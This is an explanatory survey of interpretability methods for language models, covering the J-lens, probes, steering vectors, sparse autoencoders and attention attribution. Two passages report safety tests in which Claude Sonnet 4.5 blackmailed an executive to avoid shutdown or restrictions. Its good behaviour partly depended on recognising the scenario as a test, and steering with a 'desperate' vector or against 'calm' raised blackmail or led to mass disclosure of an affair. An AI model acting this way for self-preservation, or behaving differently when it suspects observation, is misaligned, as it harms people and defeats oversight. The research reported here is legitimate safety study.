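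They also estimated the direction of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging hidden vectors over prompts that implied it. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder outside it. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they also held the concept's J-space values fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer as expected in only 6%.

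Some of this difference follows from the method, since J is an average of effects on the output and directions chosen with it should therefore have large effects for their size. The fall from 28% to 6% is stronger evidence because it suggests that even the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

Seeing a word in the lens does not show that the model is using it for the current task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often across tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. Even after the swap, the model continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports reports and flexible reasoning, while more routine processing bypasses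 it.

The same method is useful in safety testing. In a scenario where an assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The model's internal representation of the scenario as artificial was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs.

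The lens can name only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and it doesn't show how concepts are related. Some readings make no sense, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this reflects the model or a failure of the lens. Swaps also fail often. When they exchanged countries, months, animals or numbers in 16 types of question, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. They caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, so monitoring the J-space would not rule it out.

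The comparison with consciousness is more disputed. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, welcomed the parallels but noted differences. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory, and it lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace. They also asked for evidence that concepts enter the J-space either fully or not at all. Later experiments partly addressed these points by showing that the J-space settles abruptly on one reading of an ambiguous input and usually holds only a few unrelated ideas.

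*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the J-lens finds something significant but warns against reading too much into interpretations made after seeing the results. The swaps are good evidence about how the model computes answers, whether or not the comparison with the brain holds. In the external commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

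### From single words to sentences

A list of tokens containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and others, 2024) gets longer answers by copying a hidden vector into a second run of the model, on a prompt designed to make the model describe it. One such prompt repeats several example tokens, such as "cat" followed by "cat", and ends with a placeholder. The researchers replace the placeholder's hidden vector with the one they want to read, and the model's continuation should name what that vector represents. If the examples are short descriptions of people and places, the model writes a description instead.

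This method needs no training, and the answer can be longer than one token. But the model can draw on anything it learned in training when it writes the answer. If a vector represents only the name "Diana", the model may add "Princess of Wales", and the reader can't tell whether that fact was in the vector or came from the second run.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's hidden vectors as input and answer questions about them. Researchers can check the answers when they know what a vector should contain. But if the vector reveals the text the studied model read, the language model could often guess correctly from that text alone. A harder test is to ask about something the studied model learned through extra training that the text doesn't mention, such as a secret it has learned to keep.

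A natural-language autoencoder uses two networks and needs no labelled answers. One network turns a hidden vector into a written description, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the vector's information. Individual statements in it can still be false, because the second network may rely on only a few accurate words.

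Gurnee and colleagues note that these methods can express relationships the J-lens can't, but require much more computation and are more likely to add content that isn't in the vector. Once J has been computed, the J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. Researchers can test a specific claim in a description by changing the hidden vector. For example, if the model has identified a spider, as a description claims, replacing the "spider" component of the vector with the one for "ant" should change both the description and the number of legs in the model's answer.

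## Directions in embedding space that stand for concepts

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether a person is male, as directions in embedding space. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a hidden vector can work only if each of these concepts has its own direction. According to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, methods that control a model by editing its hidden vectors depend on this hypothesis.

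### Three versions of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use "linear representation" for at least three claims:

- "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences between word vectors point the same way;
- a weighted sum of a hidden vector's coordinates predicts the concept;
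- adding a certain vector to a hidden vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

For a model's final hidden vector, the claim about differences implies the claim about prediction. Let **h** be that vector, and let **u** with a word as its subscript be that word's column of W_U. Softmax divides every word's exponential by the same sum, so the sum cancels when we compare two words:

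log(P(queen) / P(king)) = **h** · (**u**_queen − **u**_king)

If the differences for all male–female pairs are parallel, one direction predicts the choice within every pair, and only the scale varies.

Changing one concept without affecting others may require a different direction from the one that predicts it. Suppose the male-to-female difference between word vectors is (1, 0) and the English-to-French difference is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log odds of the French "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead still raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

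### Choosing a dot product

The directions for predicting and changing a concept differ in this example because (1, 0) and (1, 1) are not perpendicular. But whether two word vectors are perpendicular depends on which dot product we use, and Park and colleagues argue that training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product. We could multiply every word's vector by an invertible matrix A and every final hidden vector by the inverse of A's transpose. This would change the angles between word vectors but leave every logit, and therefore every prediction, the same. Steck and colleagues found the same freedom in recommender systems, but only for rescaling. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

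Park and colleagues propose a dot product under which two concepts are perpendicular if they can vary independently, as sex and language can. They call it a causal inner product. To find one without listing every concept, they assume that learning whether a random vocabulary word is French reveals nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Many products fit this assumption, and they have no principle for choosing among them. They use the simplest:

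⟨**u**, **v**⟩ = **u**ᵀ Cov⁻¹ **v**

Here Cov is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The formula is similar to standardising each coordinate, but it also corrects for correlations between coordinates.

In the example, suppose the word vectors vary independently along (1, 0) and (1, 1), with variance 1 along each. The covariance matrix then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Under the new product, the two concepts are perpendicular. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse gives (1, −1), the direction that changes sex without changing language.

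Park and colleagues tested whether concepts correspond to directions in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts, each defined by 4 to 63 pairs of words. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between the two words' embeddings pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, these differences aligned with the direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

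One steering test used prompts such as "Long live the", which the model completes with "king". Adding the male-to-female direction raised "queen" relative to "king" but hardly affected "King" relative to "king". At the highest steering strength, "queen" ranked first and "king" was no longer among the top five words.

The evidence for the causal dot product is mixed. In LLaMA-2, most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular even under the ordinary dot product, although the causal one did better for some, such as word frequency. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the ordinary product failed to reflect how concepts are related, while the causal product still worked. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend the method to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, and test it on more than 900 of them.

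*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post, objects that the perpendicular directions reported in both studies turn up almost everywhere. The objection is fair, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. It doesn't affect the steering results, or the finding that related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlap. But these tests cover only the unembedding and the final hidden vector, while most steering happens in earlier layers.

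### Probes and control tasks

In earlier layers, researchers often find a concept's direction with a probe. They run the model on labelled texts, store the hidden vectors **h** from one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels. For a yes/no property, a linear probe computes **w** · **h** + b and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts **w** and b but not the model. They then measure the probe's accuracy on texts they kept out of training.

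A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on both a real task and a control task. The real task was to predict parts of speech from the hidden vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

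| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

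*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give "love" a single tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task looks nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe and not from the hidden vectors. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing simple probes on the same vectors than as an absolute measure.

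A probe may classify unseen examples accurately without having learned the intended concept if those examples come from the same source as its training texts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to recognise which of 15 emotions a character felt, even when the character hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right 39–83% of the time, against 6.7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. They suspect the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

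### Readable does not mean used

A hidden vector contains far more information than the model needs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden vector at the last position in a decoder-only transformer.

For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random parameters have no chance of landing on it. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of parameters that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. They also show that gradient descent can't move a randomly initialised model onto the thin set. They made about 5 billion comparisons per model among 100,000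 prompts and found no two identical vectors.

They also wrote a program that recovers the prompt from its hidden vectors. It starts at the first position, tries tokens until one reproduces the stored vector, then moves to the next. It recovered all 100 of their 20-token GPT-2 prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Anyone who stores a user's hidden vectors is therefore in effect storing the user's text. The program needs the vectors at every position, although in theory the last one is enough. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the difficulty as finding the prompt efficiently, since only one prompt is possible.

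Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing. The same theorem makes a probe's success less informative. If the vector determines the whole prompt, a powerful enough probe could learn any property of that prompt, whether or not the model uses it. The theorem also covers randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing. A linear probe's success is still informative because it shows that the property is easy to read from the vector, but it doesn't show that later layers use it.

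Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a case in which models represent a structure in their hidden vectors but apparently don't use it. They placed unrelated words on an invisible grid and showed models a long random walk between neighbouring words. As Park and others had reported in 2025, the words' hidden vectors gradually took on the shape of the grid, with neighbouring words moving closer together. The models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the open model OLMo 2, reliably continued the walk with a valid next word when they had to answer immediately. They struggled when a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer, although their vectors reflected the grid just as well.

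In a harder task, the models had to infer a rule, such as "give the word two steps down", from examples and apply it to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid, they were right about 40% of the time. For one-step rules, picking a random neighbour from the walk would give about 30%. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues found that the words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The models may therefore fail partly because they carry too little information about the grid forward to where the task requires it.

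Larger reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Their hidden vectors are not public, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the models represented the grid without using it.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) more directly compares what a probe can read from a model with what the model uses. It takes a linear probe's verdict on whether one thing causes another and the model's yes/no answer from the same run. It reports that models can encode the direction of causation even when their answers don't express it. To stop the probe from memorising items, the paper keeps each question and its reversed version in the same data split and runs a control with shuffled labels.

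### Steering with a direction

To find out whether a direction matters, a researcher can change it. The usual recipe is to average the hidden vectors of texts that have a property, subtract the average for texts that don't, and add a multiple of the resulting vector **v** while the model runs:

**h** → **h** + α**v**

A negative α suppresses the property.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that represents truth, using short statements that were clearly true or false, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. In LLaMA-2 models, the hidden vectors of true and false statements separated along a line, and probes trained on one topic often worked on others. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes this as a generalised "truth direction". Transfer to negated statements was less reliable unless the training data included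 them. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text. These probes did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, so the direction did not just measure how probable the wording was.

They then prompted the model to label statements as true or false. Adding the direction to the hidden vectors of a false statement shifted the model's answer towards "true", and subtracting it from those of a true statement shifted the answer towards "false". Directions computed from differences between averages shifted answers more than directions from logistic regression, a standard linear probe, although both classified statements about equally well.

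The earlier two-dimensional example suggests why. If switching from male to female moves a hidden vector by (1, −1) and switching from English to French moves it by (0, 1), the best probe for sex is (1, 0), because its output doesn't depend on language. But adding (1, 0) to the hidden vector changes both sex and language. Subtracting the average vector for male texts from the average for female texts gives (1, −1), which changes only sex, provided that both sets of texts contain the same mix of languages.

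### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues used averages in the same way on a much larger model. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the hidden vectors over each emotion's stories, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each story, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. To reduce unrelated influences, they also removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral texts.

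They checked that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. One prompt read "I just took {X}000mg of Tylenol and all my pain is gone", where X was either 1, a safe dose, or 8, a life-threatening one. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose.

For the main steering experiment, researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

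They then added emotion vectors at the words describing half of the activities and kept the other half as controls. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise means that an activity that used to win half the time against an opponent would win 77% of the time. Each added vector was half as long as a typical hidden vector, which is large enough that it might have disrupted the model generally, but that would not explain why different vectors pushed preferences in opposite directions. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion had predicted preferences in the unmodified model.

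Sofroniew and colleagues made smaller changes, at most a tenth of the typical length, in a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions on itself. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the test too often. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail substantially more common, and adding "calm" made it much rarer. Subtracting each vector had the opposite effect. The fall in blackmail when they subtracted "desperate" suggests that the model was already using this direction, whereas adding a vector shows only that it can influence the output.

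When the researchers strongly subtracted "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the executive's affair, which they did not count as blackmail. The measured rate of one harmful behavior can therefore fall because the model has switched to another that is just as harmful.

The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, not a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

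### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require a researcher to decide in advance which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for directions without labels. They are designed for features stored in superposition, where the features' directions overlap.

Three features can share a plane if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. When only the first is active, the hidden vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two are active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and their dot products are both 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the vector is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. Elhage, Hume and others showed in *Toy Models of Superposition*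 (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements when their input features are rarely active.

An SAE tries to undo this overlap. It is a network with one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the vector **h** that it reads. Each unit *i* computes an activation fᵢ, which is zero or positive, and has a direction **d**ᵢ of length 1. The SAE rebuilds the vector as

**ĥ** = **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

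and training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activation so that only a few units are active for any one vector. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two.

The penalty also makes activations too small. If a vector contains exactly 1 unit of a single feature, the loss at activation f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

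Researchers usually call each unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) a "feature" and label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. But a feature may not match a property that the model represents. Suppose the vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two separate SAE features would incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum would have an activation of √2 and a penalty of only about 1.41λ, with the same reconstruction. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the feature labelled "starts with S" does not activate on "short". Chanin and others found this behaviour in trained SAEs in 2024 and named it feature absorption. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and found that many features appeared in only one of them.

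The SAE's reconstruction error, **h** − **ĥ**, is the part of the hidden vector that its features don't capture. To measure how much this error matters, researchers replace the hidden vectors with their reconstructions and let the model continue. When OpenAI did this in 2024 with an SAE of 16 million features on GPT-4, the predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An explanation in terms of features can therefore leave out information that affects the model's predictions.

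### Comparisons with simpler methods

If a researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples, an SAE seems to offer little. *AxBench* (Wu and others, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models, and SAEs were not competitive at either task. Simple methods such as the difference between averages were best at detection, while a written instruction in the prompt steered the models better than any method that edits hidden vectors.

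Part of the problem was that *AxBench* took its concepts from the SAE features' automatically written descriptions. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead improved detection a great deal, but it gave up the SAE's advantage of not needing labels. The strong result for prompting matters more for controlling a model than for explaining one, since an instruction in the prompt doesn't show which internal direction produced the behaviour.

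Kantamneni and others (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs in conditions that should favour them. They trained probes on 113 datasets, including versions with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE features sometimes gave the best results on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. SAE features also helped reveal faulty labels and misleading patterns in the data, but simpler methods could reveal the same problems.

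SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In the GPT-2 circuit for finding the right name, SAE features suggested that the word "and" plays a role, which researchers would have had to suspect already to train a probe for it. The researchers confirmed this without the SAEs, so the finding did not depend on how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the model's activations. Sofroniew and colleagues already had a list of 171 emotions, so averaging hidden vectors was enough to find the directions.

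## Why a head attends where it does

Ablation can show that a head matters, and the head's OV circuit shows what it copies, but neither explains why the head attended to one word rather than another. Relevance propagation often treats the attention weights as constants, so it doesn't explain them either. A head computes its attention scores from hidden vectors, which researchers can write as sums of features, so features offer a way to explain those scores.

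### A score as a sum over pairs of features

The attention score for a query position *i* and a key position *j* is **x**ᵢ Ω **x**ⱼᵀ, where Ω stands for W_Q W_Kᵀ/√d. This formula is bilinear, which means that if we hold one of the two vectors fixed, the score is a linear function of the other. An SAE splits each hidden vector into a bias **b**, feature directions **d** multiplied by their activations, and an error **e**. Let f stand for the activations at the query position and g for those at the key position. Multiplying everything out gives

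score = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (**d**ₘ Ω **d**ₙᵀ)

 + Σₘ fₘ (**d**ₘ Ω **b**ᵀ) + Σₙ gₙ (**b** Ω **d**ₙᵀ) + **b** Ω **b**ᵀ

 + **e**ᵢ Ω **x**ⱼᵀ + (**x**ᵢ − **e**ᵢ) Ω **e**ⱼᵀ

The first line has one term for each pair of features, and the bracketed part is that pair's strength. The second line contains the bias terms. One pairs the query's bias with the key's features and measures the head's tendency to attend to a feature whatever the current token is. The third line contains everything the SAE did not capture at either position.

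Suppose there are only two features, with activations of 2 and 1 at the query position and 1 and 2 at the key position. The first feature in the query matches the first in the key with a strength of 1.5, the second matches the second with a strength of 1, and the other pairs have no effect. Ignoring bias and error, the score is

2 × 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 5

The first pair contributes 3 points, which disappear if we remove either the query's feature or the key's. The points belong to the pair, so it would be wrong to credit 3 to each feature.

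A large term in a position's score doesn't necessarily explain a large attention weight, because the softmax computes each weight from the scores at all positions. If the first position has a score of 5 and the only other position has a score of 4, the first gets 73% of the attention. Removing the first feature from the query lowers the first position's score to 2. If the other score stays at 4, the first position's weight falls to 12%. But if the removed feature also contributed 3 points to the other score, the scores become 2 and 1, and the weights don't change. To explain the weight, a researcher has to compare the terms at different positions.

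Many models also rotate queries and keys by position, so Ω, and therefore the strength of a feature pair, depends on the distance between the two tokens. If a pair's query and key directions line up in a single rotated plane, a strength of 1.5 falls to 0.75 when the relative rotation is 60° and to zero at 90°.

### Which heads carried the information

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and called it QK attribution. They wanted to explain the attention weights, which earlier attribution graphs held fixed. Anthropic researchers use these graphs to trace an output back through the features that led to it. When Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the earlier kind of graph showed that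 a feature at the first "Sally" had raised the logit of "Sally", but not why any head had attended there.

Before explaining a head's attention, a researcher needs to know which heads carried the information. Kamath and colleagues compute a "head loading" for each head and each link between a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* in the next layer:

loading = aₛ aₜ (**v**ₛ W_V W_O **v**ₜᵀ) × attention weight

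Here aₛ and aₜ are the features' activations, and **v**ₛ and **v**ₜ are their directions. The part in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns one feature into the other. If the activations are 2 and 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV strength of 0.5 has a loading of 0.9. A head with a weight of only 0.2 but a strength of 3 has a loading of 1.2, so it contributes more to the link.

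The calculation is practical only between neighbouring layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any of the heads or bypass them all, so there are 13 options per layer and 2,197 routes across three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE for every layer, so that each link spans a single layer. The drawback is that links through MLPs are no longer linear, and the attributions may hold only for the prompt being studied.

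### Names, opposites and correct answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the simplest account of induction, a head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" because an earlier head recorded that "Sally" came after "Aunt". In Haiku, the heads that did this attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The earlier step also depended on meaning, because query features for first names at the first "Sally" matched key features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues did not examine the effect of position, which could matter in a text with several titled names.

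To test the explanation, the researchers changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. When the researchers removed these features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This test is more specific than ablating the heads, which would also have removed what they copied.

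The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads at once to get this effect. They suspect that other heads in later layers compensate by attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop, as in the Hydra effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many to get the same effect. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish how the other heads compensate.

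Several pairs of features can also contribute to one score independently. After "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", Haiku predicted "Sue". Query features for "Mary" matched key features for "token after 'Mary'", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. Pairs that combined a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributed little, so no single pair of directions could account for the score. In a later rhyming example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a head at the end of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream", because a query feature for an "-ea" sound matches a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. This resembles induction, but the head matches sounds instead of identical tokens.

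Kamath and colleagues also studied a French prompt meaning "The opposite of 'small' is", which Haiku completed with "grand" ("big"). A limited set of heads linked features for "small" to features for "large". These heads' attention scores depended on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" ("small") or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

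*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar mechanism, in which features related to "large" and "opposite" affect where a few heads attend, and those heads' OV circuits then turn the representation of "large" into that of "small". In both cases, QK attribution explains when the heads retrieve the word, while the OV circuit changes its meaning.

#### Choosing an answer from a list

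In another prompt, Haiku chose among 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the year World War II ended. The heads that selected option B responded to "correct answer" features in the keys. Part of this response came from the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. Query features for multiple-choice questions strengthened this tendency.

Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features at option B, and in some runs also added them to A or C. They report that the resulting changes in Haiku's answer supported this mechanism. They could therefore explain the head's attention by these features, but they could not fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because the SAEs' error terms hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

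*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a blog post, argues that this can't be the general mechanism. If the options come before the question, causal masking prevents the model from using the question when it processes the options, so it can't yet mark one as correct. On sets of questions that three Llama models answered with at least 90% accuracy in either order, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the right answer whether the question came first or last.

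This is good evidence that these Llama models don't depend entirely on "correct answer" features. But it doesn't rule out such features when the question comes first, because the same heads could respond to different information in the two cases. The post acknowledges this limitation and notes that it measured only direct effects. Its results also don't conflict with the Haiku experiment, in which the question came first.

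#### Checking a claim by attending to it

Sometimes the attention score itself makes the comparison that the model needs. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and "discordance heads", which did so when the two didn't fit. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and the pair "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve "yellow" and compare it with the colour in the question.

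Replacing some of the "yellow" in these heads' queries with "red" changed where they attended and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of even one such head could also flip the answer. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. In the first equation, a query feature for numbers five apart matched a key feature for "5". The researchers found no clear sign that the model had computed the sum first.

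These experiments are persuasive because altering the features that were supposed to direct attention produced the expected change. But they cover a handful of chosen prompts in one model, and Kamath and colleagues don't report how often the method gives a clear explanation. They still have to find important negative terms by hand, including those that keep a head from attending to a competing position.

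### Isolating one property with pairs of keys

A researcher who already knows which property to look for doesn't need an SAE. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare keys that match a query on one property with keys that don't in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. For each query **q** and key **k**, they multiply every coordinate of **q** by every coordinate of **k** to form a matrix. They average these matrices separately over the matching and non-matching pairs, then subtract the non-matching average from the matching one.

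Suppose the first coordinate of each query and key is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is always 2. The averages are

| | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First × first coordinate | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| First × second coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second × first coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second × second coordinate | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The second coordinate adds 4 to every dot product whether or not the categories match, so it cancels in the difference, and only the first coordinate contributes.

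In a real head, the property rarely lies along one coordinate, so Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part pairs one query direction with one key direction and has a strength, called a singular value. The rank of the property, or how many dimensions it occupies, is the number of parts needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size.

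The first test of the method used small attention heads trained on artificial data with known properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When the head had too few, it stored the properties in superposition, and the method no longer separated them correctly.

Lee and colleagues then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In Llama, they studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list, such as all the fruits. Each of five categories occupied a single dimension. To test these directions, they swapped only the parts of two keys that lay in this five-dimensional space, where one key came from an item in the requested category and the other from an item outside it. This moved much more attention from the first item to the second than swapping five random dimensions did, but some attention remained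 on the first item, so other properties also affected the scores.

A second experiment used prompts that assign items to boxes, followed by a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" A model can find the box by the item's place in the list or by the item's identity. Lee and colleagues used nine items per prompt and found nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. In these heads, place usually occupied two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. The directions for place also worked with items not used to find them.

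The random comparison is fairly weak because keys may vary little along random directions, so swapping those parts would barely change them. Lee and colleagues found that the directions encoding an item's place in the list are among those along which queries and keys vary most. Swapping these parts could therefore have a larger effect partly because it changes the keys more. A stricter comparison would swap parts along other directions with similar variation. The experiments still show that changing a small part of the keys can redirect attention to a chosen item.

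The method can also split an attention score into a part due to place, a part due to identity and a remainder. In one example, this showed that a head's match on place favoured the wrong box, an error that might not be visible in the final attention weights. When the directions for place and identity overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever property the researcher removes first. Because the researcher chooses the properties in advance, the remainder may include other properties that matter just as much.

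### Tracing signals between heads

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, avoid choosing properties in advance by applying SVD to the QK circuit itself. This splits each attention score into one term per pair of directions:

score = Σₖ (**x**ᵢ · **u**ₖ) σₖ (**v**ₖ · **x**ⱼ)

Here **u**ₖ is a direction at the query position, **v**ₖ is the paired direction at the key position, and σₖ is the strength of the pair. Unlike the SAE expansion, this one has no error term, but its directions have no labels and may not correspond to features.

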